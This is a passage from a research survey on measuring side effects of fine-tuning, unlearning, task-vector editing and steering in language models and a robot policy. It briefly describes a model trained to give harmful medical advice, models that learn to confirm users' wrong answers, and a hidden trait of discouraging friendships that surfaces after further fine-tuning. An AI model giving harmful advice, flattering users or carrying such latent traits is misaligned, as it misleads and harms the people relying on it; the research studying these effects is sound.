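Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's general behavior, as the insecure-code experiments showed. In 2025, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to prevent this when developers have little data showing the behavior they want to preserve.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained to give harmful medical advice while staying aligned on every other subject. This is a clear test of whether a behavior can be confined to one topic. The preservation data were about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In the other experiment, the small model Gemma-2B was trained to find greatest common divisors. Every answer that a user proposed in the training data was correct, and the model's response confirmed it. The model got better at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers, including ones that it could correct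 when asked directly.

Azarbal and colleagues present the results as Pareto plots. For the medical experiment, they plot the share of harmful answers to medical questions, the target effect, against the share of aligned answers to broad questions. All methods faced a trade-off between learning the task and preserving alignment. Mixing the alignment examples into the training data did not prevent the side effects, and giving those examples enough weight to prevent them made the model worse at the intended task.

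The best method was a fairly simple penalty on KL divergence, applied only to the alignment examples. KL divergence measures how far the new model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. The penalty outperformed more elaborate methods, such as removing the part of each training step that would affect the alignment examples. Other researchers independently found that it beat mixed training on the same medical data, and repeated runs varied little. The ranking is less certain in the mathematics experiment, where the confidence intervals were wide.

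The plots do not show how this ranking would change with other preservation sets. The medical experiment measures general alignment only by the share of answers that a judge model scores at least 80 out of 100. An answer whose score falls from 95 to 81 therefore does not change the plot, while one that falls from 81 to 79 no longer counts as aligned. The mathematics plot combines performance on the trained task with performance on related tasks, so two methods at the same point may have taught the model different things. The unwanted agreement was stronger on other mathematical topics than on capital cities or medicine, so testing only capital cities would have made the side effect look smaller.

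### Does resistance to bad hints cost useful ones?

Consistency training also aims to prevent unwanted agreement, by making a model give the same answer with and without a cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four versions on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. BCT trains the model's written answers, ACT trains its activations, and AttCT trains its attention patterns. RMCT uses reinforcement learning to equalize how often the model picks the suggested option with and without the cue.

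Earlier evaluations of these methods used only cues that named a wrong answer. All four methods work by that standard, since each made both models follow the trained kind of cue less often. They also seem selective, because accuracy on questions without a cue fell by at most 0.05. Gupta and colleagues added a preservation set of cues that name the correct answer.

They measured two losses of influence:

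- The harmful drop is the fall in how often a wrong cue misleads the model on questions it answers correctly alone.
- The helpful drop is the fall in how often a correct cue leads the model to the right answer on questions it answers wrongly alone.

A method counted as selective if it reduced the influence of wrong cues by at least 0.05 and reduced the influence of helpful cues by no more than half as much. No method came close. On Gemma, the reduction for helpful cues was 1.10 to 1.32 times the reduction for wrong cues, and on Llama, it was 1.24 to 1.36 times for three of the methods. BCT's ratio on Llama was 3.55, mainly because it hardly reduced the influence of wrong cues.

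These two measures use different questions, so Gupta and colleagues also compared correct and wrong cues on the same questions, all of which the model answered wrongly without a cue. When the cue came before the answer options, the original models followed each kind more than half the time. Training reduced the influence of both kinds by about the same amount. The difference between the two drops ranged from −0.02 to +0.07, with positive numbers meaning that correct cues lost more influence.

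How much this matters depends on how often users are right. Suppose a model knows half the answers, the harmful drop is 0.30 and the helpful drop is 0.36. Suppose too that users are equally likely to be right whether or not the model knows the answer. If a share c of their suggestions is correct, accuracy changes by

0.5 × (1 − c) × 0.30 − 0.5 × c × 0.36.

Training then raises accuracy by about eight points if 20% of suggestions are correct and lowers it by about eight points if 70% are. It has no net effect at about 45%. About 20% of the suggestions in the training data were correct, so a test with the same mix would make the training look beneficial. A tutoring service whose students often guess wrong might well want this change, but a company whose experts use the model to check their work probably would not.

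Some loss of helpful influence may be unavoidable, because the cue contains no evidence and the model has to recognize a correct answer it failed to find by itself. The model could still do better than ignoring all cues, for example by giving them more weight when it is unsure. Gupta and colleagues tried to get a similar result from BCT by making the training answers depend on whether the cue was right. One variant, which used the correct labels, lowered the ratio on Gemma from 1.26 to 1.06. But it reduced the influence of wrong cues less than ordinary BCT did, so the change had mostly weakened the training.

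The cue's position also changed the result. All training cues came before the question. On separate test questions with the cue in that position, every method removed at least 80% of the influence of wrong cues. When the cue came after the answer options, ACT and AttCT removed only 14% to 28%. The helpful drop was then mostly smaller than the harmful drop, but both were small. An evaluator who tested only late cues could conclude that the training spares useful cues, when it has little effect on any cue in that position.

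### Mean and worst case in robot control

Robot control has an advantage for this kind of evaluation because the developer can often list every skill the robot learned. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, removed single skills from a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The model had learned ten household tasks in a simulator. For each task, they subtracted a task vector, scaled by a strength α, then let the robot attempt all ten.

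At α = 1, subtraction suppressed the target skill in seven cases, but in two of these it also destroyed every other skill. In the other three cases, the robot could still perform the target task, although its success rate on one fell to 30%. Wang and colleagues then chose a strength for each of the five more promising targets and tested the results from new starting positions, with 20 attempts per skill. The robot failed all 20 attempts at each of the five target tasks.

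For three of the targets, they checked the effect on three other skills when choosing α. For the other two, they chose α using only the target's results. The table compares the checks made when choosing α with the later test on all nine other skills.

| Skill removed | α | Mean success, three skills | Mean success, nine skills | Mean retention, nine skills | Success on worst skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
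| Open the middle drawer | 0.75 | 75% | 74% | 78% | 35% |
| Put the wine bottle on the cabinet | 1.00 | 57% | 62% | 65% | 0% |
| Put the bowl in the top drawer | 1.00 | 53% | 47% | 48% | 0% |
| Push the plate to the front of the stove | 1.00 | – | 62% | 65% | 0% |
| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | 1.25 | – | 4% | 4% | 0% |

All five edits had perfect target results, but retention averaged 52% and ranged from 4% to 78%.

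The three-skill panel predicted the nine-skill mean to within about six points each time, but a small panel can easily miss the worst damage. If an edit destroys one of nine skills, three skills chosen at random will include it only a third of the time, and a single skill only a ninth of the time. In an early test, removing the drawer skill at α = 1 left success at putting the bowl on the stove at 100%, but success at putting it in the top drawer fell to 0%.

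The near-total collapse came from an edit whose strength Wang and colleagues had chosen without a panel. At α = 1, the robot still put the cream cheese in the bowl in 3 of 20 attempts, and it retained 64% of its performance on the other skills. Their rule required zero successes, so they raised α to 1.25. That eliminated the successes, but retention was only 4% on the new starting positions. The new positions could have contributed, but retention changed by less than four points for the three targets kept at α = 1. Even a small panel would probably have revealed the problem.

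The mean and the worst case can lead to different judgments of the same edit. Removing the wine-bottle skill left an average retention of 65%, but at least one skill had stopped working entirely. The same average might be tolerable if every skill had become only somewhat less reliable. Noise does not explain how low the worst cases were. Even the drawer edit, the mildest of the five, left one skill at 35%, whereas the lowest of nine measured rates would typically be about 59% if all nine skills had a true success rate of 74%.

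Wang and colleagues also compared methods for removing the drawer skill. All of them reduced it to 0 of 20 successes.

| Method | Mean success, nine skills | Success on worst skill |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93% | 85% |
| Retraining without the skill | 96% | 85% |
| Gradient difference | 88% | 35% |
| Task-vector subtraction | 74% | 35% |
| Gradient ascent with training on other skills | 66% | 0% |
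| Gradient ascent alone | 0% | 0% |

Gradient difference is clearly ahead of task-vector subtraction on the mean across skills, but the two tie on the worst-preserved skill. The retrained model preserved all nine skills, so none of them depended on the one removed, and the losses are damage caused by the methods. This comparison covers one target and one training run per method, so it doesn't establish a general ranking.

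An average can depend as much on which edits it includes as on which skills. Wang and colleagues leave out the three edits that failed to remove their targets. At α = 1, these edits retained only 44%, 10% and 37% of performance on the robot's other skills, so including them would have lowered the average from 58% to under 48%. These figures contradict the paper's reason for the exclusion, which was that the other skills survived only because the edits had not worked. Listing these edits separately is still reasonable, because an edit that fails to remove its target cannot be selective.

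Robot control also needs a measure that covers the whole task, because a small error in one movement changes the next camera image and can lead to further errors. In one comparison, adding two task vectors raised the ordinary prediction loss less than subtracting one, but it did more damage. The robot lost both tested skills after the addition and kept one at 90% after the subtraction. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the number of successful attempts for the target and every other skill, along with the mean and worst retention.

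## What changes when the intervention was trained or tuned on the preservation sets?

In the robot experiments, Wang and colleagues chose the strength of some edits by checking three other skills, then included those three among the nine skills on which they tested the edits. Such double use is common because a preservation set can serve as training data to protect behavior, as a selection set for choosing an operating point, and as a test set for measuring the damage that remains.

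Measured retention tends to be too high when the same questions are used both to train or tune the intervention and to evaluate it. Training on a question can teach the model its answer, so a correct answer afterwards doesn't show that the intervention preserved what the model already knew. Choosing a setting by its score on certain questions favors settings that did well on them by chance. How many questions an evaluator has to hold out depends on the claim they want to support.

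| Questions in the test | What high retention can show |
|---|---|
| Rewordings of trained questions | The model knows what it has just practiced |
| New questions on trained topics | Protection extends to other facts on those topics |
| Questions on new topics | Protection extends beyond the trained topics |
| A kind of keep set with no part in training or tuning | Protection extends to a kind of input the developer did not prepare for |

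SUITE holds out questions in its closer tiers and whole topics in tiers 11 to 15, but its training data includes every kind of preservation set it tests.

### Testing on trained questions

Peleg and colleagues measured how misleading the first row of the table can be. They imitated the older benchmark LKF, which tests retention on rewordings of the keep questions used in training. For the Challenger request, they trained models on 125 keep questions about the topics in tiers 1 to 5, such as the loss of Columbia. They then tested the models on unseen questions about the same topics.

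| Method | Trained questions, reworded | Retention | Unseen questions | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.7% | – | 36.0% | – |
| NPO | 76.5% | 2.76 | 20.8% | 0.58 |
| PDU | 46.4% | 1.68 | 24.0% | 0.67 |
| GradDiff | 44.9% | 1.62 | 13.6% | 0.38 |
| JensUn | 26.9% | 0.97 | 36.0% | 1.00 |
| RMU | 26.1% | 0.94 | 37.6% | 1.04 |
| JensUn++ | 24.1% | 0.87 | 32.0% | 0.89 |

The two question sets differ in difficulty, so the retention columns give the fairer comparison. NPO almost tripled the model's score on the trained questions but lowered its score on the unseen ones by more than 40%. The three methods that did best on trained questions did worst on unseen ones.

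These three methods train the model on the correct answers to the keep questions. The original model answered little more than a quarter of those questions correctly, so it had much room to improve. JensUn, RMU and JensUn++ (the method that Peleg and colleagues propose) instead train the model to reproduce the original's behavior, right or wrong, which teaches it few new facts. A retention far above 1 therefore suggests that the test may overlap with the training data, though a retention near 1 doesn't rule this out.

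Scores on the trained questions are also a poor basis for choosing a setting. When Peleg and colleagues raised NPO's learning rate from 9 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁵, the model's score on the trained questions rose from 76.5% to 92.0%, and the share of target facts it still revealed fell from 16% to 4%. The higher rate was better on both measures, but MMLU accuracy fell from 56.7% to 32.8%, not far above guessing, and the win rate of the model's free-form answers fell from 41.3% to 4.5%. Peleg and colleagues avoided this setting because they also looked at answer quality.

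### Choosing a setting on the test questions

A developer who uses the test questions to pick a setting will overestimate retention, even if the model never trains on them. If the settings are equally good and their scores differ only by independent random errors with standard deviation s, the best score exceeds the true value by about 0.56s on average for two settings, 1.27s for six and 1.87s for 20. Similarly, the worst score among several noisy preservation sets overstates the damage.

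Peleg and colleagues chose their settings for the Challenger request using the same evaluation questions on which they report scores. Six of the settings they tried for JensUn++ left at most 4% of the target facts. These six scored between 48.2% and 50.5% on about 650 keep questions, with a mean of 49.4%. If any two settings differ in correctness on 10% of the questions, s is about 0.9 points, and the best of six equally good settings would score about 1.1 points above the mean. The chosen setting scored 50.5%, which is also 1.1 points above the mean. Unless this setting really is better than the others, its retention is probably closer to 0.97 than to the 0.99 implied by the reported scores. The bias is small here because the test is large, but with only 25 questions it would be more than five points.

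Chen and colleagues also reused their test data when they compared ten methods for models that process images and text. They selected a version of each method by its mean forgetting and utility score on the same data they used for the reported results. They didn't use the robustness tests for selection, so only the robustness scores are free of selection bias. Four of the ten methods had higher utility than the original model, which could be partly due to selection and partly to further training on keep data.

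Tuning on one request can distort the target effect too. Peleg and colleagues tuned on the Challenger request and then applied four requests to the same model, one after another. GradDiff left 4% of the target facts on the Challenger request alone, but an average of 38% across the four. The share rose from 0% to 14% for JensUn and from 0% to 3% for JensUn++. GradDiff's retention hardly changed (0.88 and 0.89). Removing several topics in succession is harder, since later training can bring back earlier facts, so the tuning may explain only part of the increase. Still, an evaluator can't tell how well a setting will work on future requests without testing it on requests that weren't used to choose it.

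### How much of a method's rank comes from its data?

In a second comparison, Peleg and colleagues used the same SUITE test but changed the training corpus. The older corpus contains only direct questions about the disaster and keep questions from tiers 1 to 5. The SUITE corpus adds reversed target questions and the other kinds of keep questions. The table shows accuracy on all keep questions and the share of target facts that a model revealed in response to at least one form of question.

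| Method | Keep accuracy, older corpus | Keep accuracy, SUITE corpus | Target facts left, older corpus | Target facts left, SUITE corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.1% | 51.1% | 100% | 100% |
| GradDiff | 23.8% | 45.2% | 16% | 4% |
| PDU | 39.5% | 46.8% | 92% | 36% |
| NPO | 40.8% | 39.8% | 96% | 12% |
| JensUn | 45.7% | 49.1% | 12% | 0% |
| RMU | 46.9% | 49.8% | 100% | 100% |
| JensUn++ | 47.1% | 50.5% | 4% | 0% |

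GradDiff's keep accuracy was 17 points below NPO's with the older corpus but five points above it with SUITE. A paper that compared the two methods on only one corpus could easily have attributed the gap it found to the algorithms.

The rise of 21 points for GradDiff is not due to the data alone, because the SUITE run also used a learning rate ten times lower and doubled the weight of the keep loss relative to the target loss. Peleg and colleagues also ran two other methods, PDU and RMU, on SUITE with the same learning rate and loss weights they had used on the older corpus. At these matched settings, keep accuracy rose from 39.5% to 43.5% for PDU and from 46.9% to 50.5% for RMU, so the new data may account for about four points for these methods.

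Better data did not raise retention for every method. With the better data, the same loss weights and almost the same learning rate, NPO's keep accuracy fell from 40.8% to 33.1%, perhaps because NPO removed far more of the target. NPO's retention fell slightly and RMU's rose, although Peleg and colleagues write that forgetting and retention both improved for every method except RMU.

How a developer arranges the data also affects how much the intervention removes. Peleg and colleagues paired each keep question with a target question in the same format. Without this pairing, GradDiff left 40% of the target facts intact instead of 4%, while keep accuracy was almost the same (46.2% against 45.2%).

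### Does protection spread to other sets?

Because the SUITE corpus includes every kind of keep question in the test, some of its benefit may be limited to those kinds. Peleg and colleagues checked this for JensUn++ by leaving out one kind at a time. Accuracy on the omitted kind went from 32% to 30% for same-form questions, from 88% to 86% for general knowledge, and from 62% to 68% for shared-word questions, a difference of three answers. For this method, the rest of the corpus seems to have protected the omitted kind each time.

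The older corpus has no questions from tier 0, the topic closest to the target, and training on it did not protect that topic. JensUn++ kept its original scores on same-form and shared-word questions, but its accuracy on tier 0 fell from 44% to zero. After training on the SUITE corpus, which has 25 tier 0 questions, it scored 36% on unseen questions from that tier. Those 25 questions probably explain most of the difference, although the target questions and the learning rate also changed.

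Training on a topic doesn't guarantee that the model will retain it. Across the requests that have a tier 0, which holds the trained topics, retention on unseen questions from that tier was 0.88 for JensUn++, 0.55 for NPO and 0.39 for GradDiff. In tiers 11 to 15, which weren't used in training, retention was 0.95, 0.79 and 0.82, respectively. But those topics are also the most distant from the target, so the higher figures are weak evidence that protection spread to them.

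Chang and Lee tested more directly whether training on one neighbor set also protects the others. They trained on each of their three sets in turn and tested on all three. They used four unlearning methods, with either the ordinary training loss or the KL divergence from the original model as the penalty. The table gives retention calculated from their average scores.

| Keep set used in training | Entity | Domain | Same form |
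|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Domain | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Entity | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Same form | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Training on same-form questions gave the best average on every set, including the two it did not use. Training on the domain set did not even protect that set. The largest gain, on the same-form set, is hard to interpret because Chang and Lee do not describe separate training and test questions. The gains of about 0.05 on the other two sets are better evidence that the training also protected questions outside its own set.

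On the domain set, same-form training improved five of the eight combinations of method and penalty and made three worse. The biggest improvement came from DPO with the ordinary training loss, whose score rose from 0.218 to 0.405. But training on the domain set raised it to 0.394, so sentence form can't explain much of that gain. The same-form set was also about 40% larger than the domain set, which could have helped. Chang and Lee's results support including same-form questions in the training data, but they don't show that sentence form caused the benefit.

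### Neighbor questions or general text?

Writing neighbor questions takes effort, and many developers use general text as keep data instead. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. Its method, MAGE, starts with only a person's name and repeatedly asks the model what it associates with that person. It turns the answers into target questions about the person and keep questions about neighbors. For example, if the target is Taylor Swift, the answer to one keep question is Ed Sheeran.

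Li and colleagues then replaced these keep questions with Wikipedia text and left the target questions unchanged. They measured retention on neighbor questions from the RWKU benchmark. With the ordinary training loss as the penalty, retention was 0.85 after training on neighbor questions and 0.82 after training on Wikipedia text. With a KL penalty, the figures were 0.89 and 0.87, respectively.

Forgetting was slightly weaker with the neighbor questions, and weaker forgetting would by itself reduce damage. If damage is proportional to forgetting, this accounts for about a tenth of the gain under the first penalty and a quarter under the second. The rest may be a real benefit of closer data, but the averages cover only eight people, so gains this small could be partly noise.

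Training on general text can also preserve performance on one test much better than on another. In the WMDP experiments by Ling and colleagues, the keep data was Wikipedia articles from WikiText, so it contained neither MMLU questions nor prompts that mixed them with WMDP questions. Their method, RA², penalizes changes to the model's activations on these articles. When they reduced the weight of this penalty from 260 to 80, accuracy on plain MMLU fell only from 56.6% to 55.3%, but accuracy on MMLU questions that followed a WMDP question fell from 43.0% to 29.3%.

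Another experiment varied how many activations from the keep text the method stores as destinations for target activations. Storing 512 instead of 5,000 left plain MMLU accuracy at 56.6% but lowered accuracy after a WMDP question to 37.7%. Neither experiment changed the amount of keep text, but both suggest that a developer who uses plain MMLU to decide how much protection is enough could stop far too early.

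Another approach is to let the model's gradients determine the keep data. A gradient shows how the weights would have to change to alter the loss on an example. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, start from an unwanted output y and estimate, for every training example x,

ρ = cos(gradient for y, gradient for x).

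Examples with a high ρ go into the target set, and those with a strongly negative ρ go into the keep set. Liu, Lin and colleagues report that this selection gives a better trade-off between forgetting and retention than selection by text similarity. They also report an advantage over sampling from examples with known labels.

A test on keep examples chosen this way would overstate retention. If ρ is negative, a small training step that lowers the loss on x tends to raise the loss on y, so protecting x also helps the model forget y. High retention on such examples is weak evidence of retention where protection and forgetting conflict, so the test set should use a different selection rule.

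### Should developers train on everything they want to keep?

One objection to holding out whole kinds of keep set is that it wastes useful training data. If a space museum needs correct answers about the shuttle, its developers should train on shuttle questions, and the tier 0 results suggest that leaving them out can be disastrous. If the museum knows what its visitors ask, new questions of the same kind are enough to test whether the model still serves them.

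When the training data includes every kind of preservation set, the test can only show how well protection extends to new questions or topics within those kinds. It can't show that everything else stayed the same, because users will also ask questions that fit none of those kinds, and the developer had no chance to add protection for them.

A developer with five kinds of preservation set can train the final model on all five and still test retention on unfamiliar kinds. This takes five extra training runs. In each one, the developer leaves a different kind out of both training and tuning, then measures retention on it. The final model will probably preserve behavior on unfamiliar inputs at least as well as the trial models did on the omitted kinds, provided the new inputs are no closer to the target than those kinds were. For a single request in SUITE, training takes about 1.5 hours and evaluation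 45 minutes, so five runs at fixed settings would take about 11 hours.

Training on keep data can also partly undo the removal. Peleg and colleagues trained finished models further on the keep questions alone. A small Ministral model that had revealed at most 10% of the target facts after JensUn++ then revealed 23%, and one treated with JensUn revealed 45%. A developer who adds keep training to repair damage therefore has to measure the target effect again.

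## How can damage outside the chosen sets be found?

Leaving out one kind of preservation set at a time tests only the kinds that the developer thought of. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard evaluations similarly miss any change their designers did not anticipate. Researchers have tried to find such changes by using a search to choose the questions, by having a language model describe how two models' answers differ, and by measuring side effects on dozens of behaviors at once.

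### Generating questions near the target and searching elsewhere

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for valid questions that the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly, even though the target texts do not contain the answer. They began with questions close to the target. For RMU, they took 200 texts from WMDP's biology corpus, extracted five keywords from each, and had a language model write harmless questions about the keywords. They then filtered out invalid questions and any that the target texts could help answer, which left 105 of 1,000.

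To find damage elsewhere, they trained a second language model to write questions:

1. The question writer turns a seed question, based on the target or keep data, into a new question.
2. The unlearned model answers it.
3. A judge model gives 10 points for a valid question with a gibberish answer, fewer points if the answer is better, and none if the question is invalid.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the writer to earn more points, with a bonus for questions unlike its earlier ones.

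Ko and colleagues kept only questions whose answers scored 10 out of 10, then applied the filter and removed near-duplicates. For RMU, this left 75 of 1,627 questions. The table shows how many answers received the lowest score, 1 out of 10, in the final scoring. MT-Bench is a general test of written answers, also scored out of 10. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on mismatched answers and on keep data.

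| Method | MMLU, before and after | MT-Bench, before and after | Lowest mark, adjacent questions | Lowest mark, searched questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 58.5%, 57.4% | 7.26, 6.96 | 45.7% | 98.7% |
| LLMU | 53.5%, 51.2% | 6.70, 5.08 | 38.5% | 89.4% |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 53.5%, 51.6% | 6.70, 5.49 | 75.2% | 89.4% |
| NPO with training on keep data | 53.5%, 53.6% | 6.70, 6.04 | 31.7% | 82.3% |

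The original models got the lowest mark on at most 1% of these questions. The contrast with standard benchmarks is greatest for RMU, which lost about one point on MMLU and 4% of its MT-Bench score but failed completely on almost half of the adjacent questions. The other methods lost between 10% and 24% on MT-Bench, so that test would have given some warning.

For RMU, the questions found by the search were mostly about viruses, vaccines and related medicine. For the other methods, they covered cooking, folklore and everyday life. When Ko and colleagues asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the model treated with gradient ascent and a KL penalty just repeated the word "here".

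### Why a search needs a control model

Ko and colleagues selected the searched questions for their bad answers, so the figures for these questions are not damage rates. Even a lightly damaged model scores very badly on such a set. Partway through LLMU training, the model still gave harmful answers to 54% of the target prompts, and none of its answers to adjacent questions got the lowest mark, but the search found questions on which its average mark was 1.7. By the end of training, 38.5% of its answers to adjacent questions got the lowest mark, while the average on searched questions had fallen only to 1.1.

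Selecting questions that the changed model answers badly can suggest damage where there is none, even if we check that the original model answers them well. Suppose each model answers a random 5% of questions badly, independently of the other. If we ask 10,000 questions, the changed model will fail about 500, and the original model will answer about 475 of those well. But the changed model will also answer well about 475 of the roughly 500 questions that the original model fails, so there is no net loss.

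*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a general way to calculate how much a successful search should change the odds that a model is damaged. Let q₁ be the probability that the search succeeds on a damaged model and q₀ the probability that it succeeds on an undamaged one. A success multiplies the odds of damage by q₁/q₀. If both probabilities are 0.9, a success leaves the odds unchanged, but if q₀ is 0.1, it multiplies them by nine. To estimate q₀, the evaluator has to run the same search, with the same budget, on an untouched model. Ko and colleagues did not do this. Their evidence is still stronger than in the case where the probabilities are equal, because undamaged models rarely answer sensible questions with gibberish.

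The adjacent questions are fairer, since Ko and colleagues wrote them without using any unlearned model's answers. But the results vary between training runs. The team repeated LLMU with three random seeds, this time adjusting all the weights, and scored each model's answers three times. The average score fell from 7.3 to 5.2, with a standard deviation of 2.1. They report a p-value of 0.016, which matches a test that treats the nine scores as independent. If the test instead counted the three separately trained models as the independent samples, the p-value would be roughly 0.2.

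A failure found by search also needs to be confirmed on new questions, because the worst of many noisy results tends to overstate the damage. If a search turns up the mushroom question, the evaluator could write 100 new questions about foraging and ask both models. A large gap on these would show that the failure extends beyond the original question's wording.

Adding the found questions to the keep data may not be enough to repair the model. Ko and colleagues trained an LLMU model further on these questions with a KL penalty, after which none of the adjacent or old searched questions got the lowest mark. But the model again gave harmful answers to 90% of the target prompts, and a new search still found questions with the lowest mark 15% of the time. Ordinary training brought back only 10% of the harmful answers but left 65.5% of the newly searched questions with the lowest mark.

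They also restarted unlearning three times, each time adding questions from the previous search to the keep data. On a fixed set of adjacent questions, the share of answers with the lowest mark went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%. Each new search found many failures, as expected from a search, but the swings on the fixed set suggest that the repairs were unreliable too.

### Looking for differences without naming them in advance

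*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that both proposes side effects and tests them. The method groups related prompts and collects answers from the original and the changed model. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a description of how the two models differ. A second language model is given this description and scores answers to other prompts from the group, without knowing which model wrote them. If its scores separate the two models better than chance, the description passes.

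With many descriptions, some will pass by luck. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank r for which

p₍ᵣ₎ ≤ 0.05 × r/m.

It accepts the first r results. On average, at most about 5% of the accepted results should be false.

The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs. Distillation here means training a model on another model's written reasoning.

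| Intervention | Personality and values (135 groups) | BOLD text completion (50 groups) | TruthfulQA (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The edited model often drifted to Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and in one group it described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits concerned Tirana, Albania's capital. A fixed benchmark of yes-or-no personality questions showed almost no change in this model because it measured only the probabilities of the possible answers, as the usual scoring of MMLU does.

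The unlearned model left more BOLD completions blank, vague or wrong, but the effect was mild. Given one answer from each model, the accepted descriptions would on average rank the two correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On personality prompts, the method proposed 135 differences and confirmed none, which is reassuring about the method. But the findings depend on the prompts, and Pope and colleagues warn that their method can miss rare failures.

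### Measuring side effects on 67 behaviors

Ong and colleagues fixed a list of behaviors in advance but made it long enough to include many that an evaluator would not think to check. Their matrix has a row for each steered behavior and a column for each of the 67 measured ones. To fill a row, they steered the model at five strengths on 96 prompts from six settings, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests. They generated four answers per prompt at each strength, and a judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviors.

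For each prompt, they fit a straight line to the scores as the strength α changes. Its slope β shows how fast behavior j changes when they steer behavior i. The matrix entry is the average slope over the prompts:

Mᵢⱼ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β₉₆) / 96.

Filling the matrix takes about 128,000 answers per model. To separate real effects from noise, Ong and colleagues divide each entry by its standard error and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. In Gemma-3-4B, 1,124 of 3,432 possible side effects passed this test. Without correction, a 5% threshold would produce about 170 false positives if steering had no side effects at all.

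Two other checks support the results. Matrices from separate halves of the prompts ranked the effects similarly, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. Steering in a random direction at 7.5 times the usual strength changed scores by only about 0.007 points, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for a typical significant effect. The scores are less certain. Another judge model largely agreed with the first, but a human rater agreed well with it on only four of 15 behaviors.

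About 64% of the variation in the matrix follows a single pattern, in which answers become more elaborate or more terse. Steering toward initiative, for instance, also adds examples and explanation. A developer could therefore detect much of the change with a few well-chosen tests, but would still miss a lot, because roughly half of the significant effects remain largely unchanged after this pattern is removed.

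### What predicts a side effect?

If side effects were predictable, an evaluator could choose keep sets where damage is most likely. But cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two behaviors' steering directions are, explained at most 23% of the variation in Ong and colleagues' side-effect matrices. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

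Ong and colleagues' own forecast follows the steering direction v through the model. From ordinary, unsteered answers, they learn a matrix W that estimates how a change at the steered layer appears a few layers later. They also learn a probe r for each behavior, which recognizes that behavior in the later activations. The predicted effect of steering i on behavior j is

M̂ᵢⱼ = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ.

For the 10% of effects it rated largest, the forecast got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Plain cosine similarity did almost as well on its own top 10%, at 66% to 75%, and the difference was not significant in any of the three models. The forecast has clearer advantages in ranking side effects overall and in covering behaviors for which no working steering direction exists.

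The forecast is much worse at finding the largest effects. The tenth of side effects it ranked highest included only about a fifth of the actual largest tenth. The size of an effect depends mostly on which behavior is measured, because some behaviors shift easily whatever the developer steers. A list of the five most easily shifted behaviors was therefore more useful. Between 42% and 54% of its entries were among the largest effects, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecast's top five. Making such a list requires measurements from earlier interventions on the same model, so it is mainly useful to developers who steer one model repeatedly.

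Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, represent each behavior by two directions instead of one. Their main experiments concern refusals of five kinds of request, including harmful, deceptive and copyright-infringing ones. For each kind, they compare activations when the prompt tells the model to comply and when it tells the model to follow safety rules. The two directions in which these differences vary most span a plane, the behavior's subspace. Before comparing two planes, they remove directions that simply track the decision to refuse or comply. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles between the planes, then

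overlap = (cos² θ₁ + cos² θ₂) / 2.

Identical planes have an overlap of 1, and planes that share one direction but are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5.

They then removed one subspace from the model's activations and measured how the balance between refusing and complying changed for the other kinds of request. In three models, the average effect on the other kinds was 91% to 96% as large as on the intended kind. Removing random planes had an effect 147 to 319 times smaller, so the spillover is not just a result of deleting any two directions. But they had taken out the general decision to refuse only for the overlap calculation, so the removed subspaces still included it, which probably explains much of the spillover.

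Overlap only weakly predicted the size of the effect. In two larger models, the correlations were about 0.35 and 0.21, or 12% and 4% of the variation, and a third model showed a different pattern. Strong effects occurred mainly when overlap was high and the removed subspace was also close to the decision to refuse, though some pairs with low overlap had strong effects too. Ong and colleagues also considered subspace overlap for ordinary steering but decided against it because extra directions tended to add nothing or weaken the prediction. An evaluator can use overlap to decide what to test first, but low overlap is not a good reason to skip a test.

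### Damage that appears only after further training

Some side effects may not show up until the finished model is trained further. In *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained two models on documents about invented characters with two traits each. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After this training, neither model discouraged friendships in any test answer. But when the researchers then fine-tuned the models only to explain science like a rubber duck, the models began urging users to let their friendships fade.

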